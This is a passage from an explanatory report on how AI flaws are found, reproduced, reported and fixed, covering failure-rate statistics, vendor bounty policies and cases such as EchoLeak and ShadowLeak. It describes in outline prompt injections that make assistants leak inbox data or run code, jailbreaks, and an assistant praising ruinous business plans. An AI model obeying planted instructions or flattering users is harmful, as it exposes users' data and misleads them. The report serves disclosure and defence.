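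A model name often refers to whatever version the vendor currently recommends. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. One, DeepSeek, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. All nine also offered dated or otherwise versioned names, so a finder can usually be more specific about the version. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one described in the company's safety evaluation.

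Testers can also easily mistake random variation for an update. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause, but random sampling could produce the same result. One failure on one day is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

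The model is also only one part of the product. Vendors usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message, and most users never see it. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Abraham and Bucknall describe other hidden parts that a vendor can change, including safety classifiers and the routing that decides which model answers a request. None of the providers they examined disclosed the routing in its replies.

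Memory and tools make the same product behave differently for different users. The health assistant might have approved the dose because three weeks earlier the finder mentioned being a nurse and the assistant stored this. Or it might have searched the web and relied on a page that its owner has since corrected. An engineer with a new account would see neither the stored detail nor the original page.

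Researchers who want hundreds of answers usually use the API, the interface through which programs send requests, instead of the chat app. They may therefore be testing something quite different from what the public uses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the API and the app for seven systems on nine benchmarks. Accuracy was lower in the app for every system, with an average gap of 3.4%. GPT 5.4 Thinking had a gap of 19% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding. That is more than double the difference between two successive GPT versions on the same test.

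The gap between app and API can be larger for behaviour than for accuracy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured how chatbots respond during troubling conversations and found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the app than through the API. For ChatGPT-5 the differences were much smaller, and the app behaved somewhat worse than the API. A finder could therefore report a real failure to refer users to help through the API, and an engineer who checked the app might see little sign of it. The finder also couldn't easily match the two versions, because none of the seven companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that had both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated model version the chatbot used.

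Finally, most finders cannot inspect the model. Someone who suspects a bug in curl can read the source code and point to the faulty line. Even with a closed desktop program, they can keep the old version and demonstrate the bug after the vendor releases a new one. With a hosted model, they have only their records of its output. Open weights let the finder keep a copy and control the temperature and hardware, but nobody can simply read the cause of a bad answer from billions of numbers.

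### How many attempts does a rare failure take?

If a failure has probability *r* on each independent attempt, the chance of missing it in *n* attempts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For the health assistant, *r* is 0.02, so an engineer who asks the question 50 times has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of seeing no failure. More than a third of engineers who ran this seemingly thorough test would conclude that the finder was wrong.

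If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, an engineer needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.98ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 149. After fifty runs without a failure, the engineer can rule out only failure rates above about 5.8% with 95% confidence.

Showing that a repair has worked takes longer. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is now below 0.1%, the vendor needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, since 0.999ⁿ must be no more than 0.05 for n runs. If one run fails, the vendor needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no other failures, for the same confidence. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a million such questions a day would produce 1,000 dangerous answers.

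A large study can still test each request too few times to catch rare failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how consistently four models refused 876 harmful requests, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that start the random draw). That produced 70,080 answers, but only 20 per model for each request. Even if all 20 were independent, they would have about a two-thirds chance of missing a failure that occurs in 2% of answers. At temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, the five seeds should give nearly identical answers, so the chance of missing the failure is higher.

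The reverse mistake is to take one bad answer as proof of a pattern. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 0.2% of questions, whatever the subject. A finder who asks 500 unrelated questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer. If the finder reports only that answer, the vendor may reasonably suspect a problem specific to that subject when there is none.

### What should a report contain?

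A report needs specific information about each source of variation, and a screenshot of one bad answer gives the vendor almost none of it.

| Source of variation | What the finder should record |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | The number of attempts and failures, and the temperature if known |
| Rounding | The time of each run and any request number the service returns |
| Updates | The exact model name, including any date in it |
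| System prompt, memory and tools | The whole conversation, any custom instructions or stored memories, and what the tools returned |
| App or API | Which one the finder used, and whether the failure also occurs in the other |
| Closed weights | Every answer in full, because the finder may be unable to produce it again |

The report should also explain how the finder chose the questions and decided which answers were failures. A summary might read: "The assistant approved ten times the maximum dose in 4 of 200 new conversations in the app on 3 March, with memory off." An engineer can tell from this that the true rate is probably between about 0.5% and 5%, and that 50 attempts may not be enough to reproduce the failure. Finders should count the conversations with no failure as well, because nobody can calculate a rate without them.

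A volunteer may need a day or more to run 200 conversations by hand, while the vendor could automate the same test in minutes. If the vendor's policy excludes irreproducible reports, the work falls to the volunteer, who has less access and less computing power.

### When does a mistake count as a flaw?

Even a perfectly documented 2% failure rate may not convince the vendor that anything is wrong. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that everyone expects machine-learning models to make mistakes, so a single mistake usually proves little. Their example is a spam filter. Reporting one missed email is almost useless, and even thousands may only call for routine retraining, but a report describing an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. However, some outputs are so unacceptable that the developer would treat a single instance as an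 issue.

They therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. This is narrower than the definition Longpre and colleagues use, because it depends on what the vendor has said the model is for. To establish such a flaw, a finder needs a written statement of what the model should do and enough evidence that it does something else.

The statement would go in an extended version of the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's uses and limits. Cattell and colleagues want the card to cover the whole product, including any filters around the model, and to give measurable targets. In one of their examples, the maker of a malware detector promises that it will miss no more than 10% of malicious files for each large customer. If a customer finds that it missed 15 out of 100, that is weak evidence of a broken promise, because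 a detector that only just met the target would do at least that badly about 7% of the time. If it missed 150 out of 1,000, the chance would be less than one in a million, provided the files were a fair sample.

The scope section lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not solve within a year, so nobody wastes time reporting them. Under a "common use" clause, the vendor would later have to add popular uses it had not planned for.

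A finder would submit a set of inputs and outputs and argue that they violate the card. The vendor could reject the report as out of scope or as based on a biased sample. In ordinary disclosure, a finder whose report is rejected can publish it so that others can check it. With a closed model, the vendor may be the only party with the data to judge whether the sample was fair. The proposal therefore lets the finder appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data without publishing it.

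The last part is automated verification. Reports would arrive in a format that software can run against the model, first to confirm the problem and then at intervals to check that it has not returned. This is a sensible response to silent updates, but Cattell and colleagues also want the reported examples added to the vendor's training data. A model trained on the examples may pass the test by learning those particular cases, so the vendor would need to keep some back or write new ones.

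The larger weakness is that vendors write their own cards. If a card promises little, few failures would violate it. According to the proposal, the sparse card for Mistral's base model would be inadequate for this process. The common-use clause and the panel would limit this problem, but only if vendors accepted them. A regulator or a large customer could insist on detailed cards, but without such pressure the most open vendors would receive the most reports.

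### The trial at DEF CON

The proposal was tested publicly in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event, in which 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports over two days and received $7,400 of the $10,000 available in prizes. The organisers had deliberately made claims in the model card that OLMo could not meet, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how many a normal product would attract.

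A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether each reported problem was significant, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the prompts that produced no failure. Few real finders are recorded this completely, and whether a finder has left out such prompts is normally one of the hardest questions a vendor faces.

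The panel still struggled with evidence. Most participants came from computer security, where one working example is enough to prove a vulnerability. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, often because they showed one instance of a known type of failure with no sign of a wider pattern. Participants found this frustrating, so during the first day the panel introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples alongside a $500 prize for systematic failures. People then produced many single jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying for them.

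One security engineer objected to both decisions, but kept talking to the panel and learned to build systematic cases. He earned $2,350 in total, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. This is one participant's experience, but it suggests security researchers can learn to collect statistical evidence if someone pays and advises them while they learn.

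The panel also had trouble identifying what participants had broken. OLMo ran alongside WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and answers. During judging, the organisers discovered that they had connected the two more permissively than they intended. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal itself. This made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see how the two were connected, so even with one of the most open models available, they could not tell whether a weakness lay in the model, the filter or the connection between them.

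Other decisions required judgement or specialist knowledge. An answer might be harmful to give to one user but useful to another, and what counts as taboo may vary between cultures. Panellists had to work out whether a chemical formula was dangerous, and consulted legal experts about other reports. They gave a full review only to reports that passed quicker checks, and recommended that vendors screen future submitters by their record. Such screening would save time, but it could turn away a pharmacist with one excellent report and no history on the platform.

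The trial showed that the process can handle 200 reports with experts on site to help. It did not test the independent panel, since the vendor's own staff helped judge the reports, while volunteers spoke up for participants. Cattell and Ghosh also co-wrote the account, so it is partly the designers' assessment of their own scheme.

### What counts as a fix?

AI vendors have several ways to address a flaw, all weaker than a corrected release like curl's. A finder who is told that a flaw is "fixed" may not know which one the vendor used.

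The quickest repair is to filter the reported input. The health assistant's vendor could block the finder's exact question, and the finder's test would then pass 3,000 times out of 3,000. A user who phrased the question differently might still get the dangerous answer. A vendor should therefore test a repair on new wordings as well as the ones in the report.

A classifier covers more cases. It is a separate model that blocks a type of request or answer, such as any approval of an excessive dose. It will also block some harmless conversations, perhaps including a doctor's question about an unusual treatment. As the WildGuard episode showed, engineers can undermine a good classifier by connecting it poorly to the rest of the product.

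Retraining comes closest to an ordinary patch because it changes the model itself, but engineers cannot confine the change to one behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues cite research showing that extra training in one subject affects answers in others. Newer versions can also get worse at things users relied on. When *Test Before You Deploy* compared Claude models on coding tasks, some versions added explanations when the task called for only code, and one wrote JavaScript when the task required Python. A vendor that retrains the health assistant would have to repeat its old tests as well as the new one.

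If an assistant can take actions, the vendor can limit what it is allowed to do. For example, the vendor could make an email assistant ask its user before sending anything to a new address. A planted instruction might still fool the model, but the user would have a chance to stop it from sending the invoices. Spring and colleagues compare this kind of measure to keeping a vulnerable file-sharing service off the public internet. The mitigation doesn't require anyone to understand why the model fails, but it doesn't help the user of the health assistant, who can be harmed just by reading the answer.

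The vendor can also change the specification. One DEF CON participant, a policy researcher, noticed that OLMo's card seemed to support giving legal advice, and showed that the model did so readily and sometimes invented its answers. The panel then added a line to the card ruling out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the well-known cases of lawyers submitting invented precedents to courts. They report no measurement of this effect, which depends on users reading the card. Changing the specification is honest when the vendor never meant to support the use, but it also lets a vendor close a report without changing what the product does.

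### Can a fix cover a whole class of failures?

The pessimistic view is that vendors can block particular failures but never fix the weakness behind them. Writing in 2020, mostly about classifiers, Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, and no public discussion of how to build a system that shielded such a model from hostile input. Facchini's more recent results show that a behaviour can outlast the model it was found in. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 of the main test runs, including runs on successor models. In a further test of six models on six pitches, the advantage appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations. But Facchini did not establish that the companies had tried to remove this bias, so the results show only that replacing a model does not automatically remove it.

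The optimistic view is that a vendor can use a few examples to recognise and block everything of the same kind, and there is some reason to think that small interventions have broad effects. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of extra training on one conversation from small models' responses to the letter "x". This shows that the effect spreads, but not that engineers can direct it. The 40-fold difference between two versions of ChatGPT-4o in how often they referred people to help is more encouraging, because it concerns a whole class of behaviour. The comparison does not show what caused the difference, or whether it would persist if a user tried to defeat it.

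How much a lower failure rate helps depends on whether someone is trying to cause the failure. Users of the health assistant don't want it to approve a dangerous dose, so cutting the rate from 2% to 0.1% would prevent 19 out of 20 bad answers. With a jailbreak, the user wants the failure and can keep trying. The vendor needed about 3,000 clean runs to be confident that the rate was below 0.1%. If the rate is exactly 0.1%, an attacker who automates 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The vendor can make this harder by limiting attempts or closing accounts, but neither measure changes the model.

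## Which AI flaws do vendors accept reports of?

Most AI companies have no written position on AI flaws. Most vendors with a written position on jailbreaks don't accept reports of them, though these vendors usually welcome reports of flaws that let an outsider read another customer's data. A vendor has little reason to invite a report of every jailbreak if it expects some to succeed whatever it does.

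Most of the evidence comes from Piao and colleagues, who examined vendors' policies as they stood in August 2025. Some of the largest developers have changed their rules since, so their programme pages are a better guide to what they accept now.

### 264 vendors and 168 policies

Piao and colleagues started from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories, including coding assistants, chatbots and machine-learning platforms. Merging products from the same company left 264 vendors. They excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website. Gartner's customers use its lists to decide what to buy, so the sample probably has good coverage of well-known commercial products. The results may not hold for small firms that build on other companies' models.

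The researchers looked for each vendor's policy on bounty platforms, through web searches and in security.txt files, which some websites publish to tell finders where to report. They found 168 documents, some of them little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws or AI products. The researchers divided their relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two researchers labelled the same 100 passages separately, and their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.816, so the labels are fairly reliable. The small number of vendors that mentioned any particular kind of flaw creates more uncertainty than the labelling does.

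### How many vendors have a channel?

Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme without payment and 8% gave only a contact address. The remaining 36% had no channel for reports of any kind. Only 8% of companies that sell the models themselves lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find those platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot.

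The study sorts vendors into three profiles. It calls 46 of them (17%) proactive, because they say something about which AI reports they want. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage AI reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI, directed reports of AI problems to a separate address or form and paid nothing for them.

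Another 115 vendors (44%) are silent, meaning they take reports but have not updated their policies to address AI. A silent vendor may still act on an AI report. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. For 49 of the silent vendors, the bounty platform's own form offers AI categories, so a finder can file a report without knowing whether the vendor considers it in scope.

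The remaining 103 vendors (39%) are labelled restrictive, which is misleading for most of them. Only seven explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel at all, and many are probably young companies that have not yet thought about disclosure.

Policies that mention AI also tend to be better in other ways. Of these policies, 67% included safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest, and 65% committed to response times, compared with 31%. This is probably because companies with experienced security teams tend to do all of these things, not because writing about AI improves a policy. Piao and colleagues also note that companies with more advanced documents were more likely to mention AI. The difference still matters to finders, because vendors that give no guidance on AI often make no promise against legal action either.

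### How AI entered the policies

Piao and colleagues compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty.

According to the study, vendors first accepted such reports in 2020, when Asana, which makes project-management software, invited reports of prompt injection. That date is doubtful, because security specialists began using the term for attacks on language models only in 2022, and the paper gives the month as June in one passage and March in another.

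Few vendors made AI-related changes in 2021 or 2022. Seven did in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and at least twenty did in 2024, including thirteen that added AI flaws to what they accepted. More than fifteen followed in the first eight months of 2025. Over half of the changes concerned which products and flaws were eligible. Vendors usually decided eligibility before working out rewards.

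Vendors' policies lagged behind research far longer for some attacks than for others. Academics published the first attack that copied a model through its public interface in 2016, but no vendor said it would accept reports of such attacks until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which millions of people could try as soon as ChatGPT was available.

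### Which kinds of flaw are in scope?

The 48 vendors named particular AI flaws 140 times, 94 of them as in scope. The table gives the counts for the most informative types.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the attacker has no permission to take | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (planting bad examples in training data) | 6 | 1 |
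| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 11 of the 264 vendors took any position on jailbreaks, and only seven on hallucinations. The counts are still safer to rely on than the paper's percentages, because the paper gives the acceptance rate for hallucinations as 17% in one passage and 14% in another.

The pattern supports the view that vendors judge an attack by its outcome. When a policy named the security goal that an attacker had defeated, such as keeping customers' data apart, it put the flaw in scope 29 times out of 32. But the rows overlap, because prompt injection is one way of getting at another customer's data. A vendor might therefore refuse a report of "a prompt injection" but accept the same flaw described as "I can read another customer's files through your assistant". The second description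 is also more useful to the engineer who has to judge the damage.

Of the 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid their usual rates. Nine paid more than they did for most conventional bugs of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Why do vendors exclude some flaws?

Eight vendors excluded reports that showed too little impact. Asana, for example, ruled out bugs with "no measurable security impact". This is reasonable when the report is only that a chatbot can be persuaded to swear. But vendors usually mean impact on their own systems or on other customers' accounts, which leaves out harm to the user, such as when a health assistant approves a dangerous dose of medicine. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products until late 2025, similarly excluded jailbreaks as content that users generate in their own session. A jailbreak rarely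 affects anyone else's account, but someone who uses one to get instructions for making a poison can hurt people who have never used the product.

Seven vendors said that some supposed flaws are just how the product behaves. The travel company Skyscanner described certain problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". That is a fair answer to a report of one mistake. But unless the vendor has written down what its model should do, as Cattell and colleagues proposed, the vendor alone decides what behavior to expect, and can decide after reading the report. A finder who shows that an assistant praises nine out of ten ruinous business plans then has no agreed standard to cite.

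Another five vendors required the failure to be reproducible. Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". This rule saves engineers from investigating failures they may never see, but it excludes rare failures that still affect many users. Vendors also seldom specify how often a failure must recur to qualify.

When OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it required a prompt injection against another user's AI agent to work at least 50% of the time. The rule is clear, but the threshold is high for an attack that someone can easily repeat. A planted instruction that works on one agent in ten would fall well short of it, yet an attacker who got that instruction in front of 10,000 agents could expect about 1,000 victims. A finder can also miss the threshold by chance. If an attack works exactly half the time and a finder tries it ten times, there is a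 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes.

Only two vendors, one of them OpenAI, excluded flaws because they could not patch them. OpenAI wrote that problems with model behaviour are not separate vulnerabilities that "can be fixed directly". A bounty works best when the report leads to a repair and the vendor can close the case. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI's newer safety bounty reserves its top reward for reports that include clear recommended steps or mitigations. But a vendor can act on a report even if it cannot fully repair the model. OpenAI and Anthropic now pay selected testers for universal jailbreaks, so they evidently find such reports useful.

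Four vendors excluded flaws because they considered the risk low. GitHub, the code-hosting service, said it would accept certain risks as "a security/usability trade-off". This is more candid than calling the behaviour expected, since the vendor admits that there is a risk and that it has chosen to accept it. But its users are exposed to the same risk, often without having read the bounty rules that disclose it.

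### Do the policies match the harm that people report?

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with public incidents and academic papers. They selected 320 incidents involving the vendors they studied from the 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database up to December 2024. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such content problems.

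OpenAI accounted for 26% of the company mentions in misinformation incidents, more than any other vendor, but its policy at the time listed such issues as "strictly out of scope". Vendors such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and to inputs that force a wrong answer, but these two problems together made up less than a tenth of the incidents.

The topics of the academic papers were closer to those in the policies than to those in the incidents. Of 260 papers on AI security from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, more than half were about forcing wrong answers, poisoning training data, or copying models and the data inside them. This is partly because the papers came from security conferences, which attract work about attackers. A paper on biased hiring software would probably appear elsewhere.

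The incident figures have the opposite bias. The database relies on journalists and members of the public, who are more likely to notice a chatbot's false claim about a politician than a quiet theft of model weights. The two percentages also measure different things, since the 41% is a share of incidents and the 5% is a share of vendors. Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss. People are publicly reporting many harms that most vendors have not invited reports of.

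### What do the largest developers accept in late 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each now run several programmes, and a finder has to work out which one covers a flaw. Google separates security and abuse reports from complaints about content.

| Kind of flaw | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that harms another user | Public safety bounty | Not named in the public bounty rules | AI bounty, depending on the effect |
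| Universal jailbreak for biological threats | Private bounty | Private bounty | Feedback tool in the product |
| Other jailbreaks | Out of scope | Email, or an open programme for some cyber jailbreaks | Feedback tool in the product |
| Harmful or false answers with no attacker | Case by case | Email | Feedback tool in the product |

Since the 2025 study, OpenAI has expanded the range of AI flaws it accepts the most. Its safety bounty covers AI agents that attackers hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around account restrictions. Staff can pass a report between the safety and security bounties, so a finder who picks the wrong one need not resubmit it. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The health assistant that approves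 a dangerous dose clearly meets the first condition. It meets the second only if OpenAI counts a new filter as a discrete step, which the finder cannot know in advance.

OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was turning a temporary bounty for the most dangerous jailbreaks into a continuing private programme. It covers universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biological safety challenge, and participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement first. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is similar and uses a set of harmful biological questions that the company shares only with accepted participants.

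Anthropic's general rules can confuse a finder. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and problems with their answers, but a few lines later Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues by email. The public bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 also exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and give a different email address for reporting them. In both documents, Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Separately, Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, meaning jailbreaks that get help with hacking.

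Google decides which reports to accept based on what the attacker achieves. Under its older rules, it accepted reports of prompt injection if the victim could not see the injection and it changed the victim's account or property. It accepted reports of model theft only if someone extracted the exact design or weights of a confidential model. In October 2025 Google moved these rules into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, but that attacks which alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data are in scope. The two statements are compatible if Google rewards prompt injection only when it causes one of the listed effects.

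Google sends complaints about content to the feedback tools inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that these tools record the model version and the user's context, which engineers need to diagnose the behaviour. Finders often cannot supply these details themselves. But a tool attached to one answer is a poor way to report a pattern. A finder who saw 4 dangerous answers in 200 conversations could flag those 4, but Google's engineers would not learn about the other 196 conversations.

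In the August 2025 snapshot by Piao and colleagues, Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mainly to adjust rewards. It had a separate severity table for AI flaws, but the study does not record its position on jailbreaks. Meta also counted as an active supporter of AI reports, despite its rule on reproducibility. xAI (now SpaceXAI) excludes "model issues" from its bounty and directs finders to a safety email address.

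Vendors' promises to reply mostly cover reports of conventional vulnerabilities. Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but the policy containing this promise excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether someone who emails a jailbreak can rely on it. Google pledges to respond "promptly" in *Expanding Transparency*, a post about its main bounty, but doesn't give a number of days. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty sets no time for a reply.

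### Do most developers exclude jailbreaks?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the strongest public criticism of these arrangements in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026). They write that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely, and name Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta. Both have first-hand knowledge of the subject and a stake in it, since Barton-Cooper has found and reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

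Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim is largely right about formal programmes. Google's rules confirm it, and the xAI rule they quote supports it, but their essay gives no quotation for Meta. They present OpenAI and Anthropic as exceptions because both run specialised programmes, although the two companies' general public bounties also exclude jailbreaks. The 2025 study supports the claim too, since eight of the 11 vendors with a position on jailbreaks refused reports of them. Across the industry, however, far more vendors state no position on jailbreaks than exclude them.

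"Entirely" is too strong if it means that people who find jailbreaks have nowhere to report them. Anthropic and xAI offer email addresses, and Google has feedback tools. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider some of these channels and find them inadequate. Google's tools let them mark an answer as unsafe, but they could not describe the method behind it and received no acknowledgement. A second Google form, for reporting illegal content, carried a warning that Google might take no action. These objections apply less to Anthropic's email route, which explicitly invites jailbreak reports and lets the finder explain the method. Their stronger argument is that an address does little good unless someone reads the reports. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's address in October 2025, he received only an automated response.

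### How far do vendors follow their own rules?

A vendor's handling of reports can be better or worse than its policy offers. Cursor fixed an AI flaw that its policy never mentioned. Anthropic applies its exclusions at its own discretion, so it may reward a report that its rules appear to exclude. Ten of the vendors in the 2025 study ran private bounties whose scope only invited finders could see. A count of written rules therefore probably understates how many AI reports vendors accept.

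The same count doesn't measure how often vendors reject valid reports or how quickly they answer, which was the main complaint of bounty hunters in ordinary software. AI reports may also go to different people than other bug reports do. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers get the conventional reports while data scientists get the AI ones, and they recommend finding out where messages to the safety addresses go.

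A high volume of reports can change what a vendor does even when its stated aims stay the same. Google says that its main bounty now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report has tripled in length as finders use AI to write them. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, describes how invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed the reviewers of a separate Google programme for open-source software, which then stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities. That programme dealt with ordinary code. Reviewers would fall behind much sooner if they had to check claims about a model's behaviour, because each claim can take hundreds of runs to check.

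From 1 December 2026, Google will automatically publish new reports to its main bounty that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Finders will be able to study these, but not the reports that Google rejects or redirects, which would show the limits of what it accepts in practice.

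## What has happened to reported AI flaws?

Reports of AI flaws have had very different outcomes. Cursor, whose policy did not mention such flaws, patched one the day after hearing about it. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, had a published address for security reports but for four months did not answer questions from a person who had reported a flaw.

The best-documented cases date from 2025 and 2026. In most of them, the vendor fixed a flaw that let an outsider steal data or run code, though some fixes took months and at least one was incomplete. Vendors did less when a flaw only changed what a model told people, or when a fix would have made the product less useful. These patterns come from a handful of cases, and the people who found the flaws chose which ones to publish.

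### Five months at Microsoft, one day at Cursor

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs. An attacker could email an employee instructions that would make Copilot send the employer's private data to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center.

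Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports Aim's and Microsoft's accounts of a flaw Aim found in Copilot. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, said Microsoft's staff told Aim the finding was "super groundbreaking". Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then discovered further problems around the flaw in May. Aim waited until Microsoft had finished fixing it and published on 11 June. Microsoft thanked Aim, said the flaw had not affected any customers, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. It also gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

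*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic account, calls this a coordinated disclosure that prevented harm. That may well be right, but any stolen data would have left through a Microsoft service, so customers depend largely on Microsoft's word that nobody had used the flaw before the fix.

Gruss thought five months was a very long time for a fix and attributed it partly to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Copilot's history only partly supports this explanation, because Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw in the product before Aim contacted it about EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier attack, in which an emailed instruction made Copilot gather data from the user's inbox and place it behind a link, which the user had to click for the attack to work. A finder discovered the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed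 it that July, also about five months later.

A later case took even longer. The Hacker News reports that a security company told Microsoft in December 2025 about a flaw it called CoSnitch, and that patches arrived on 18 August 2026. CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot, so a different team may have handled it. But novelty no longer explains much when a fix takes eight months. It seems more likely that these repairs are slow because an assistant connected to email, files and the web has many parts, and Microsoft has to change several of them without breaking the rest.

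*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database's own analysts gave it 7.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI developers have an incentive to understate how serious jailbreaks are, because they like to advertise models that withstand outside testing. Microsoft's higher score is a partial counterexample, although EchoLeak was a data leak rather than a jailbreak, and Microsoft could announce the score and the fix together.

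Aim's research team, AimLabs, had a very different experience with Cursor. CyberScoop reports that the team told Cursor on 7 July 2025 about a flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's computer. Cursor included a patch in version 1.3 a day later. Both attacks began with planted text that the AI system followed, and Aim reported both flaws, so the finder's skill or manners cannot explain the difference.

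The kind of product probably explains some of the difference in repair times. Hosted software is normally quicker to repair, but Microsoft's hosted product took longer than Cursor. Microsoft's time is how long it took to protect every customer, whereas Cursor's is the day it took to write a fix, which left anyone who kept an older version exposed.

### Can an outsider confirm the repair?

A Cursor user can look up the version number, and a researcher with a copy of each version can run the same test on both. This comparison isn't possible with Copilot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of EchoLeak's catalogue entry, has only a dash where the affected version number would normally go.

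Microsoft now publishes advisories for flaws in its hosted services even though customers have nothing to install. In its notice for another Copilot data leak, *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft says it has "fully mitigated" the flaw and issued the identifier only for transparency. This gives customers a permanent record of the flaw, but they have to trust Microsoft that the fix is complete. An outsider could try the attack again, but if it failed, that might only mean Microsoft had blocked that particular wording.

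The problem is worse when data theft leaves few traces. ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that searches the web and the user's connected accounts to write a report. A malicious email could make it send private messages from the user's inbox to an attacker. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, the data left from the service's servers, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring might show anything. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August, but did not acknowledge the fix until September. For about a month, customers could not have learned from OpenAI that the flaw was fixed, and their own logs might not have shown that it had existed.

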